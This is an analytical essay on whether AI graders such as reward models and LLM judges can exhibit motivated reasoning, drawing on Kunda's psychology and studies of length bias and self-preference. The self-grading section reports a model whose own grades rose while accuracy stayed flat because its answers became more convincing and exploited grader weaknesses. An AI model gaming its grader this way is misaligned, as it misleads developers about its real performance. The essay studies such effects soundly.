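# Whether motivated reasoning can be attributed to AI graders that lack desires

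## Motivated reasoning in people, and the models that grade

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a goal, such as the wish to be healthy or to have been right, pulls a person toward one conclusion more strongly than the evidence does. Social psychologists have argued about it since at least the 1950s. The idea may also apply to AI models, now that developers use them to grade the work of other models. A grader is any model that scores, ranks or gives a verdict on an output. Some of the mistakes graders make are biased in one direction. Whether to call this bias "motivated", when the grader may not want anything, depends partly on the models and partly on what psychologists meant by the word.

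Suppose a language model gives a short essay 6 out of 10. In a new conversation, someone submits the same essay with an added line naming the model as the author, and the model gives it a 7. At most one of these scores is right, because the essay is the same. If the added line raises scores over hundreds of essays, the model is making a directional error, which is a systematic error toward a favoured conclusion. A favoured conclusion is a verdict the grader leans toward more than the evidence supports. The term "directional error" does not imply a cause. The usual term for a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs of others is "self-preference", but that partly suggests a motive.

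If a teacher raised an essay's mark on learning that she had written it, the obvious explanation would be that she wanted the essay to be good. When a model does the same, there are more mundane possibilities. Its training text may often place its name near praise, or the added line naming it as the author may serve as (poor) evidence of quality, as a famous byline does for human readers. Something in the model may also play the role that the wish plays in the teacher. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the wish does in the teacher, and psychologists have a fairly detailed account of that.

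### What a goal does to reasoning

The account comes from Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of several decades of experiments. Critics in the 1970s had shown how to explain every experiment on the subject without any motive. They argued that people reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. For example, a student who thinks she is clever and then fails an intelligence test has good reason to doubt the test. Kunda thought the dispute had dragged on because researchers had neglected the mechanism by which wishes influence beliefs, so she proposed one.

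When a person wants to conclude that she will do well at university, that goal affects which memories she searches, so she recalls more of her successes than her failures. In one experiment in the review, subjects led to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour than other subjects did, and in another they recalled it faster. The goal also affects which beliefs she constructs. She may combine what she has recalled into a new theory, for instance that her particular traits are the ones that lead to academic success.

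Motivation also affects which rules of inference a person applies. The evidence comes from a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says the car was green, and readers learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are. People usually ignore how common the cars are. But subjects who were asked to answer as if they were the lawyer for the green car company used that figure, and they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green when green cars were rare.

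On Kunda's account, however, people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to be rational and to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They draw the conclusion they wanted if they can build one, and give it up if they can't. The search for support misleads them because it feels objective. They don't notice that they have looked through only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have found equally good grounds for the opposite view.

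The goal behind motivated reasoning need not be conscious. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan gives the example of students whose loyalty to their institutions distorted what they saw. The students wanted to feel solidarity, but solidarity was not their reason for seeing things as they did. Kahan adds that calling reasoning "motivated" describes a process without explaining it. An explanation has to identify both the need or goal and the mechanism through which it acts, and it seems fair to require the same for machines.

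### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguishes between an accuracy goal, which is to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and a directional goal, which is to reach one particular conclusion. Both influence which beliefs and strategies a person brings to a problem. A person with an accuracy goal uses the strategies she considers most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal uses those she considers most likely to yield the answer she wants.

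Experimenters induce an accuracy goal by making a wrong judgement more serious while leaving every conclusion equally attractive. They tell subjects that they will have to justify their judgements to others, that the judgements will become public, or that an evaluation will affect the life of the person being evaluated. In one set of studies that Kunda reviews, some subjects acted as graders, judging the quality of essays, and those with an accuracy goal relied less on ethnic stereotypes. Other subjects with accuracy goals gave less weight to first impressions, and stuck less closely to an arbitrary starting number when they estimated probabilities.

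In experiments by Philip Tetlock, expecting to have to justify a judgement made subjects less biased only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Subjects told afterwards, just before giving their verdict, were as biased as those who didn't expect to justify theirs. This suggests that the goal of justifying a judgement affects how people take in the evidence, and that the improvement is more than a late attempt to look sensible.

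However, an accuracy goal helps only people who have a better reasoning strategy available and recognise it as better. In one experiment, subjects judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views on capital punishment, even after experimenters told them to be objective. They stopped when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. In another experiment, irrelevant information swayed subjects more when they expected to have to justify their judgments, apparently because they thought harder about all the information.

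People can also hold both goals at once. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat the two as separate quantities, so someone may care a great deal about being right and also badly want one answer. Following common practice, they reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates. Kunda suspected that adding an accuracy goal to a directional one could make the bias worse, because someone who thinks harder will find more arguments for what they want to believe. No one had seriously tested this when she wrote.

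### Three experiments

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told subjects they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some had been told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The subjects hoping for green, for whom an unchanged strip meant bad news, waited a lot longer before they accepted the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert that Decision Science News reprints in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

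The critics of the 1970s would have objected to this experiment. Students tend to think they are healthier than average, so a result that means illness is surprising to them as well as unwelcome, and it is reasonable to look longer at a surprising result. Kunda raises this objection against two earlier studies that used a fictitious enzyme deficiency, and it seems to apply equally well to the strip experiment.

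An experiment she ran with William Klein is harder to explain away. Before playing a history trivia game, subjects saw a sample of another player's performance, in which he got a perfect score. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. The future partners judged him better at history than the future opponents did. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, and a player's role is no evidence of how much history he knows, so a difference in the subjects' prior beliefs can't account for the difference in their judgements.

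The opponents also supported their lower opinion by rating the average student as better at the game, which makes a perfect score less impressive, and by giving luck a larger part in his result. But they did not deny that they had seen him answer everything correctly, and they still judged him better than average.

The third experiment uses a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7, because only those two could break the rule. In a typical study, about 20% of people get it right. Most look for cards that could confirm the rule, and they overlook the 7.

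Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a version of this puzzle in 2002. The students first filled in a questionnaire that clearly sorted nearly all of them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly the strength and changeability of a person's emotions. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to test one of two rules about a sample of monks and rabbis, either that everyone low in lability had died early or that everyone high in it had. Some students were therefore testing a rule that implied early death for people like themselves.

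Of the students given a threatening rule, 46% chose the right two cards, compared with 10% of the rest. Performance depended on whether the rule's wording matched the student's own lability, and neither factor made a difference alone. Dawson and colleagues say that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't, and people look for the card that could refute the rule only when they ask the stricter question.

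This result separates two things that are easy to run together. A directional goal is not the same as an error, since here the students who wanted the rule to be false reasoned better than those with nothing at stake. Offers of money for a correct answer, which ought to strengthen an accuracy goal, have done little for performance on the task. (The experiment is also a little less clean than the trivia game. People do somewhat better at testing rules that they already suspect to be false, and a healthy student may simply doubt that her temperament is going to kill her.)

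### How much work the motive does

The trivia game makes it hard to deny that motives matter in people, but it leaves open how much. Kunda considers a version of her own account in which motives play a very small role. The goal may only lead people to ask themselves a slanted question, such as "Is my date nice?" rather than "What is my date like?" They then test the hypothesis as they ordinarily would, in a way that favours confirmation even when they have no stake in the answer. In one experiment, subjects read a long description of a woman and some days later judged whether she was suited to a particular job. They had no reason to want either answer, yet those considering a job for an extravert reported more extraverted facts about her, and those considering a job for an introvert reported more introverted ones.

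If that is all a motive does, then asking "Is the conclusion I want true?" and asking "Is the conclusion I expect true?" may involve equivalent processes, and much of the contrast between motivated and unmotivated bias disappears. Kunda accepts this consequence and says that slanted questions alone could have produced all the examples of motivated reasoning in her review. She also describes an alternative, in which the motive continues to influence the reasoning after the first question. A person who finds no fault with a study's method then asks whether the researcher is competent, and after that whether the results are weak, until they find a reason to reject the unwelcome conclusion. In 1990 Kunda could not say which account was right.

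Later theory has developed the common-mechanism view in more detail but has not resolved the question. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) use a single network model to explain motivated reasoning, the halo effect, hindsight bias and several other biases. In their model, reasoning settles into a coherent pattern and goes wrong when incorrect or overweighted elements dominate the network. On this kind of account, a wish would be one of several sources of excess weight.

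Psychologists were persuaded that motivated reasoning is not purely cognitive mostly by evidence about physiological arousal. When people freely argue for a position they don't hold, they tend to shift their own opinion toward it afterwards. Experimenters gave some subjects a tranquilliser, and the shift did not occur. Kunda took such findings to rule out a purely cognitive explanation. If arousal were part of what motivated reasoning is, AI graders could not engage in it, because language models have no bodies. But Kunda treats arousal as one of several possible cues from which a person can infer that she is worried about something. Where the reason for worry is plain, as after the diagnosis of a deadly disease, she expects arousal to play little or no part. Arousal is therefore good evidence of a motive in people, but not part of the definition of motivated reasoning.

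### Four marks of a motive

Kunda offers no checklist, but her account and the experiments suggest four things to look for in a reasoner whose wishes are in doubt.

1. The error follows the reasoner's interest. In one study subjects read an article which claimed that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, and men showed no such difference. Nor did women when the article described the risks as less than serious. Taken alone this mark is fairly weak, because people with different interests often have different prior beliefs too.

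2. The error changes when the interest changes and the evidence does not. This is what happened in the trivia game, and it deserves the most weight, because a difference in prior belief cannot easily imitate it. It does require that the experimenter change the interest without giving the reasoner any new information about the question.

3. The reasoner reaches the favoured conclusion by varying means. A person who wants to think less of an opponent can credit luck, or raise her estimate of everyone else, and if one route is closed she may take the other. The human evidence is thinner here than one might expect. The subjects who played the car company's lawyer used a statistical rule that helped their side, but the experiment could not show that they would have dropped the rule had it hurt them.

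4. What the reasoner can justify limits the error. The opponents in the trivia game still rated a perfect scorer above average. In a similar experiment, men who expected to date a woman did not rate her any more favourably than other men did when all they knew about her was her taste in food, colours and the like, presumably because there was so little to build a case from. But a limit of this kind has other possible causes, for example a compromise between a new opinion and an old one.

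None of the four marks mentions a feeling, so they can be applied to a machine. But whoever applies them to a grader has to identify its interest independently of its errors. We can do this with people because we already know that they would rather not be ill and would rather win at trivia. Without this requirement, any consistent error, even a miscalibrated thermometer's, would count as motivated reasoning, because it could be said to serve an interest in making that error.

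Researchers have not settled how personal an interest must be to produce motivated reasoning, even in people. Hutmacher and colleagues think that relevance to a person's self-concept or identity is the most straightforward predictor of how much motivated reasoning will occur. On that view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. They also point to evidence of motivated reasoning in simple reinforcement-learning tasks, where people learn by trial and error which choices are rewarded and nothing about the self is at stake. It remains open whether those low-level biases share a mechanism with those in social and political judgement. If they do, a grader's lack of anything like a self-concept would be a weaker reason to deny that it engages in motivated reasoning.

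### The models that grade

The model that scored the essay is an LLM judge, a language model that gives its verdict in text, often with reasons. Many LLM judges are general-purpose chat models prompted with the task and the criteria, without special training as graders. Developers train other judges for the job by reinforcement learning. Such a judge writes a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as reasoning before its answer, and then a verdict. The training makes it more likely to produce the kind of output that earned a reward. A reward model is a simpler grader that outputs a single number with no written reasons. Developers train it on preference comparisons, which are pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one.

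These differences affect where one could look for the four marks, so an answer that holds for one kind of grader may well fail for another. A reward model gives no readable justification, so the idea that justification limits its errors must be reinterpreted before anyone can test it. A prompted judge gives reasons, but any goal it has must come from the prompt or from training for other purposes. A judge trained by reinforcement learning has been rewarded for its verdicts, which is somewhat closer to having a stake in them.

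### The sceptical argument

There is an argument that no experiment could find motivated reasoning in AI graders, because they are not the kind of thing that can have it.

1. Motivated reasoning needs a directional goal.
2. A directional goal is a desire.
3. Graders have no desires.
4. So graders do not reason from motives, whatever their errors look like.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Kunda defines motivation as any "wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task, which gives some support to the claim that a directional goal is a desire. But in the same passage she declines to discuss how people represent such motives, so her definition leaves open what a desire has to consist of.

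One of the experiments she relies on also fits the premise badly. The subjects who answered as the car company's lawyer had no stake in the company. They were told which side to argue, and that was apparently enough to change which rule they used. A sceptic can reply that playing a part is a poor model of real motivated reasoning, and Dawson and colleagues have a similar worry about earlier experiments that gave people hypothetical goals. That reply is reasonable, but it also makes the lawyer experiment much weaker evidence about motivated reasoning in people.

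On the functionalist reading, a grader has a motive if it has a trained disposition that plays the same role as a motive does in people. Functionalists accept that motivated reasoning needs a directional goal, but their next step depends on what "desire" means, which philosophers dispute. If a desire must involve felt wanting, functionalists deny that a directional goal is a desire. If a desire is itself a disposition of the right kind, they can agree that a directional goal is a desire and deny that graders lack desires. In both cases, the conclusion that graders cannot engage in motivated reasoning fails if some grader has such a disposition.

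On the deflationary reading, a grader's directional errors are statistical bias, and talk of motives adds nothing true. Its defenders can accept all three premises and stop there, but then their position depends entirely on what a desire is, and no result about how graders behave could count against it. They can also make a riskier claim, which experiments could show to be false. They can grant, for the sake of argument, that a goal might be something less than a desire, and claim that graders lack even that, because their errors don't shift with an interest in the way the trivia players' judgements did.

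## What training gives a grader in place of a goal

Psychologists count an accuracy goal as a motive, just as they do a directional one, so describing a biased grader as a system that only aims at accuracy and sometimes misses still attributes a motive to it. Hutmacher and colleagues call reasoning under an accuracy goal "non-directional motivated reasoning" and cite Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's claim that all reasoning is motivated. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* lists truth as one of three fundamental human motivations, along with value and control.

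If a goal is a desire, and graders have no desires, then graders don't have the goal of being right either. In Kunda's account, a wish distorts the reasoning of someone who is also trying to be rational. A grader without goals isn't trying to be rational, so it makes no such attempt for a wish to distort. Sceptics can accept this and stop saying that graders aim at accuracy. Or they can say that a grader has an accuracy goal in a sense that requires no desire, but then they need to explain why it couldn't have a directional goal in the same sense.

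### Is all thinking motivated?

One might argue that graders have an accuracy goal because all thinking involves motives. In *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking*, Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston (2020) argue that motivation is indispensable to how people form beliefs. They reject the contrast psychologists often draw between cognition and motivation, in which the two compete as people process information. They combine research on why people seek or avoid knowledge with a theory called active inference. On this theory, the brain keeps a model of the world and reduces the mismatch between that model and the senses, either by revising the model or by acting. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates the idea with exam results. A student who thinks she did well goes to find out her grade, while one who thinks he failed goes to get something to eat.

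"Wishful" has a technical meaning here, which *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) explains. On this theory, an agent seeks the observations its model leads it to expect. Someone who expects to be drinking coffee but isn't searches the cupboards until he is. He could also expect gloom and look for that, so a wish in this sense need not be for anything pleasant. Fisher and Hohwy add that such an agent isn't directly concerned with truth. It needs beliefs that fit its observations, and reality constrains it because an expectation of coffee keeps failing where there is no coffee.

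The psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that active inference leaves out something essential. They criticise the theory in general, not the "wishful thinking" paper. In their view, explaining behaviour requires both belief-like and desire-like states. A belief-like state tracks what is probable, and should change when it doesn't fit the world. A desire-like state tracks what is valuable to the agent, and when it doesn't fit the world, the agent has reason to change the world.

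Yon and colleagues argue that a single prediction cannot do both jobs at once. According to active inference, a person reaches for a mug because her brain predicts that her hand is already there, and gives this prediction so much weight that the arm moves to make it true. But giving the prediction more weight means giving incoming evidence less, so the brain should lose track of the hand while it is moving. In fact, people monitor their reaches and correct them mid-movement. Yon and colleagues also mention addiction, in which someone can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

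Some researchers who work with the theory do not accept the criticism. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defines desire as a layered kind of inference and concludes that the belief-desire dichotomy is unnecessary. But Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, point out that newer versions of the theory score courses of action partly by whether they lead to preferred outcomes. An agent that works this way can believe it is in one state while desiring to be in another. If Junker and colleagues are right, the theory again includes desires and preserves the distinction that Yon and colleagues wanted.

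The claim that all thinking is wishful doesn't help much in understanding graders, even if it is true. If every inference is wishful, a grader's correct verdicts are as motivated as its biased ones, and calling an error "motivated" doesn't distinguish it from a correct verdict. The theory also concerns agents that choose what to observe, while a typical grader receives two answers and cannot seek more evidence.

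Yon and colleagues allow that belief-like and desire-like states can be implicit and need not belong to the person as a whole. One of their examples is a loss function in a reward system, which bears directly on graders. In machine learning, a loss function is the quantity that training minimizes. Developers train reward models with one, and they train some LLM judges with its counterpart, a reward that training maximizes.

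### Reward models predict what labellers choose

For each pair of answers in its training data, a reward model has the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Here x is the prompt, y_preferred is the answer the labeller chose, and y_rejected is the other one. The reward model's score for an answer y to the prompt x is r(x, y), so the expression in the outer brackets is the gap between the two scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this gap into the model's estimate of the probability that the labeller would choose y_preferred. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The logarithm and the minus sign turn the estimate into a penalty, which is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

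The formula comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It has a term for which answer somebody picked, but none for quality.

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, labellers choose the longer one 60% of the time. The average loss on such pairs is smallest when the model also gives the longer answer a 60% probability of being chosen. The best score gap g in favour of the longer answer therefore satisfies σ(g) = 0.6, which gives g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. A model with this gap would have an average loss of 0.673 on these pairs, against 0.693 for a model that ignored length. The difference is small, but it means training pushes the model toward favouring length.

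If a shorter answer is better by 0.3 on the same scale, labellers who didn't care about length would choose it 57% of the time, since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. But length counts 0.405 against it, which leaves a gap of −0.105, so the model gives the better answer only a 47% chance of being chosen (σ(−0.105) ≈ 0.47). That prediction is correct if labellers do add length and quality together in this way.

However, a grader usually has to pick a winner, and a reward model picks the answer with the higher score. The longer answer scores 0.105 more, so it wins every comparison of this kind, not just 53% of them. The model fits its labels as well as any model could, but it still makes a directional error about quality. This can happen without anyone wanting long answers, because the labellers may take length as a sign of care.

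The pattern is less clear in real preference data. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used a regression based on the same Bradley–Terry model to analyse 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on the choices of the human judges, who were researchers. Four language models judged the same pairs. Gemma and Qwen, which are general-purpose models, strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork, a model trained specifically for grading, favoured them only slightly.

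In this case the bias toward length can't be a copy of the preferences of these human judges, and training for the job may have reduced it. That is only a guess, as Hou and colleagues tested a single specially trained judge. Skywork also had a strong bias of another kind. For each standard deviation by which an answer's citations outnumbered its rival's, the researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose it, and Skywork was 12.8 points less likely. (The researchers could open the cited sources and the models could not, so the two groups weren't doing quite the same task.)

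### Judges rewarded for the right verdict

An LLM judge trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for agreeing with a verdict the developers already know. In *J1* (2025), the judge reads a question and two answers, writes a chain of thought and names the better answer. The reward is 1 if the choice is correct and 0 if it isn't. The judge makes several attempts at the same pair, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. *J1* also adds a consistency reward, which the judge receives only if it picks the correct answer both when that answer is shown first and when it is shown second.

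According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), rewarding the final verdict is now the dominant way to train LLM judges with reinforcement learning. This method gives every word of the judge's reasoning the same credit, whatever it contributed, so if the judge picks the right answer for a bad reason, training reinforces the bad reason too. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses a prompt that breaks the judging into steps, but its reward also depends on the final judgement.

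How training affects a bias depends on where the known verdicts come from. Suppose they come from the labellers in the length example, who pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. On such pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets an average reward of 0.6. A judge that picks it 60% of the time gets only 0.52, because its choices don't always match the labellers' on the same pair. A judge that picks at random gets 0.5. The policy with the highest average reward therefore always picks the longer answer, even though the labellers only mildly prefer it.

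The consistency reward wouldn't prevent this. A judge that always picks the longer answer picks the same one in both orders, so it still earns 0.6, while a judge that picks at random each time is right in both orders only a quarter of the time. Rewarding consistency discourages a bias toward whichever answer comes first, but not a bias toward a feature, such as length, that stays the same when the answers are swapped.

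Some developers avoid using human preferences altogether. The judge in *JURIST* (2026) chooses among candidate programs, and running the programs against test cases shows whether it chose correctly. Labels produced this way don't reflect anyone's preference for length. If the tests are thorough, this is about as close as training comes to rewarding accuracy itself. But a lot of grading involves work like essays, for which nobody can write such a test.

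### Judges that inherit their habits

A prompted judge is a model trained to predict text and then to be a useful assistant, and the person who sets up the grading adds only a prompt. Hou and colleagues told their judges that they were experts in synthesising scientific literature and should assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and use of citations. Such a prompt is much like an experimenter's request that a subject be accurate, and it leaves open whether the model then has an accuracy goal.

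Some evidence suggests that such instructions have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence against length bias to the prompt, each judge gave the same verdict as before at least 97% of the time. A plain request to be objective also failed with the people who judged research on capital punishment. The parallel deserves little weight, though, because a request to be fair would leave an ordinary statistical habit unchanged, just as it would a strong motive.

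Asking for reasoning seems to help more. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Qwen 3 models as judges without training them for the task. They took pairs of answers in which one was verifiably correct and had another model lengthen the wrong one. Their largest model, still small at 4 billion parameters, scored 73.9 when it answered directly and 83.5 when it reasoned first, on a measure of how well its verdicts held up against this padding. On the most difficult conversational pairs, it scored 59.5 and 71.9 respectively.

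Kunda suspected that harder thinking can worsen a directional bias in people, but the Qwen judge became less biased when it reasoned. This is mild evidence that its preference for long answers doesn't come from a directional goal, though reasoning may just have made it better at noticing that the padded answer was wrong.

A grader's bias toward long answers could plausibly come from its training as an assistant. If the reward model used in that training favours long answers, the assistant learns to write them, and it may then rate highly the kind of text it has learned to write. In that case, the bias comes from a loss that developers minimised to train the reward model, a different model with another purpose.

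### When a model grades its own training

Developers sometimes let one model both write answers and grade them, and then train it on the grades. This can reward leniency. If training reinforced giving high grades, the model would soon give high grades to everything. Developers can avoid that by reinforcing only the answers, but grades can still rise without the answers getting better. The model may learn to write answers that exploit weaknesses in its grading. And because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, training on the answers may also change how the model grades.

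*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that when a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with its own grades as the reward, the grades rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. The researchers repeated the training with the same data and algorithm, but rewarded answers for exactly matching the correct one. Accuracy then rose by 0.03, and the gap between grades and accuracy moved by less than 0.01. So the inflation came from using the grades as the reward.

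The judge's leniency before training also seems to matter. Qwen3-4B initially accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13%, and Llama's grades inflated less. On programming problems, a smaller Qwen model accepted about 45% of its own wrong programs because it judged them by how plausible they looked instead of running them.

Part of the effect came from a change in how Qwen3-4B wrote its answers, which had become more convincing. The researchers also gave those answers to independent judges, without any retraining, and found that the effect wasn't confined to the model's own grading. The model's leniency toward its own answers can't explain that part of the result.

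To find out whether the judge itself differs, researchers have to hold the answers fixed. *DRACO* (2026) does this by comparing the smaller model being trained with a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, on the same grading requests from a training run. The judge had three jobs in that system, and the smaller model agreed well with GPT-5.4 on only one of them. Where the two disagreed, the smaller model may have been too lenient, too severe or just unreliable.

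Training against a judge doesn't always inflate scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewarded a small model with a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct, and checked all 25,600 answers per run against an answer key. The judge's average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. A more conventional judge built on the same base model was less accurate, but it undervalued the answers, by 0.09 to 0.13. Optimising answers against a judge can therefore inflate scores, but how much depends on which mistakes the judge makes.

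### Three things "goal" can mean

Someone who says that a grader's goal is accuracy may mean the developers' goal, which was to build a system that recognises good answers. That is a goal in the ordinary sense, but the desire behind it is the developers'. Nobody thinks that a bathroom scale is trying to get your weight right, although its purpose is as clear as the grader's.

"Goal" may also mean the quantity optimised in training, such as the Bradley–Terry loss or the reward for a matching verdict. The length example shows that this quantity can differ from the trainer's purpose even when training goes perfectly. The quantity is also not part of the finished grader. Computing the loss requires the labeller's choice, which is missing when a reward model scores a new essay. The model then has no loss to reduce, only the weights produced by training.

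For this reason, the remark by Yon and colleagues about loss functions doesn't settle the matter in favour of the functionalist. They are thinking of a reward system that is part of an animal and can influence what the animal does next. The Bradley–Terry loss belongs to the training program, which the developers can delete without changing any of the grader's scores.

Finally, "goal" may mean a state inside the trained model that steers its verdicts the way a goal steers a person's reasoning. This is the sense that matters for motivated reasoning, but we can't infer that such a state exists from the trainer's purpose or the training objective, because very different mechanisms can produce the same loss. For example, two reward models could give identical scores to every answer in the training data. One might represent what labellers tend to like and check each answer for anything relevant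 to that, while the other adds points for length, headings and a polite opening. We could tell them apart only by testing them on new cases or examining their internals. Even the first model might only be predicting what labellers will like, which is closer to a belief than to a desire.

The claim that a grader "only aims at accuracy" is therefore true of most graders if it means that their developers wanted accuracy. If it means that the training objective is accuracy, it is roughly true of a judge like JURIST's and less true of a reward model, which is trained to predict people's choices. If it describes a state inside the grader, it needs evidence beyond the training objective.

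The same gap allows a directional disposition to arise even when the objective rewards only accuracy. Suppose developers train a judge of computer programs on flawless test results, and in 80% of the training pairs the correct program is the longer one because it handles cases the other misses. When the judge can't determine which program is correct, picking the longer one earns an average reward of 0.8, so training reinforces that habit. The developers then use the judge on programs from a model that pads its code with useless lines. The judge systematically errs in favour of padded programs, even though every label it was trained on was correct.

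## The functionalist reading: a motive as a trained disposition

Suppose the judge that learned to pick the longer of two programs does so across many tasks and programming languages, whenever it can't tell which program is correct. It then has a fairly general disposition to favour long programs. On the functionalist reading, this disposition is a motive if it affects the judge's verdicts the way a directional goal affects a person's, regardless of what the judge is made of or whether it feels anything.

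Functionalists define mental states by what they do, just as we call anything that keeps time a clock, whether it runs on gears or quartz. Motives suit this treatment fairly well. In the trivia game, the experimenters inferred a motive from a change in the players' judgements, without measuring any feeling. If a state can be a motive in a person because of how it steers her judgement, even when she is unaware of it, sceptics need to explain why a state that steers a grader's judgement in the same way can't be one.

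Whether a trained disposition counts as a motive depends largely on how we specify the role that motives play. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about desires in *AI Wellbeing*: functionalism can't settle whether an AI system has them until someone specifies their role. A loose specification for motives would require only that verdicts lean toward one conclusion across varied cases. A strict one would require the goal to work in all the ways that Kunda describes. A reward model can easily meet the loose specification but can hardly meet the strict one, because it doesn't construct justifications for its verdicts. An LLM judge that reasons in writing might meet both.

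Critics call strict functionalism chauvinistic, since it can deny a mind to any creature whose psychology differs from ours. Loose functionalism seems to attribute motives even to thermostats. The most defensible version is somewhere in between, and treats a motive as a disposition that steers judgement toward a conclusion and switches to other available means when the first ones stop working.

### Desire as a disposition to act

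The sceptical argument relies on the premises that a directional goal is a desire and that graders have no desires. Whether these are true depends on what a desire is. According to one influential theory, a desire is a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen tends to go to the kitchen.

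A reward model only gives scores. If it scores longer answers higher, we could say that it desires long answers to win and correctly believes which answer is longer. But we could equally say that it desires good answers to win and believes that longer answers are better. With a person, we would look at what else she does. If a teacher takes length as a sign of care, she stops being impressed when she notices that a student has pasted in the same paragraph four times, but if she simply wants long essays to win, she doesn't mind. We could try the pasted paragraph on a reward model, but if the score stayed high, the model might just have a belief about length that doesn't respond to evidence. On Stalnaker's theory, a reward model may well have a desire, but it is unclear which.

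An LLM judge gives us more evidence. We can tell it that one author had to keep to a word limit, ask it to explain its choice, or ask it to advise the authors before it grades them. If its advice, explanations and verdicts all favour long answers, even after it has agreed that the extra length is worthless, a desire for long answers to win explains this better than a belief that they are good.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, say that desires also direct attention. This comes close to Kunda's claim that a goal affects which memories a person searches. An LLM judge might show something similar by listing three flaws in one essay and overlooking the same flaws in the essay it favours. (The networks behind language models contain a mechanism called "attention", but they use it for every verdict, biased or not.)

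Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is more demanding because it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of what makes up a belief. He treats a being with only the other dispositions as a borderline believer. If we extend this to desire, an unconscious LLM judge with the right behaviour would be a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wonder whether the requirement is well motivated, because they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that including experiences helps the theory explain more.

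Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which are language models with a memory and written goals, have desires. One agent in a simulated town started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's desire with a sentence in its memory stating what it desires, because this sentence guides its plans. A grader's prompt can contain such a sentence, for example that the most accurate answer should win. But a judge that favours its own essays without being told to has no such sentence about its essays, so their argument doesn't show that it desires its essays to win.

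### Desire as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well and no other practical method does. He calls treating it this way the intentional stance. We can also predict a system's behaviour from its physics or its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it to. Neither method helps much with a chess computer. To predict its next move, an opponent has to ask what it wants to capture and what it expects her to do.

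We can often predict a reward model's behaviour from its design. If we know that developers trained it to predict labellers' choices, and that the labellers liked long answers, we can predict that it will favour long answers. Predicting its score for a particular essay is harder, but we would do it by thinking about what the labellers liked, without supposing that the model likes anything.

LLM judges are a better candidate. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, including where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted its answers without attributing to it the belief that Balzac married there. By the same reasoning, a judge that marks an essay down for saying Balzac married in Paris believes that the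 essay is wrong.

Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires. On Dennett's method, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and language models have no needs, since they don't have to sustain themselves or reproduce. Frankish grants them only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which requires giving cooperative replies to whatever text arrives. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Anything else a language model might seem to want is either an illusion or a means of playing the game.

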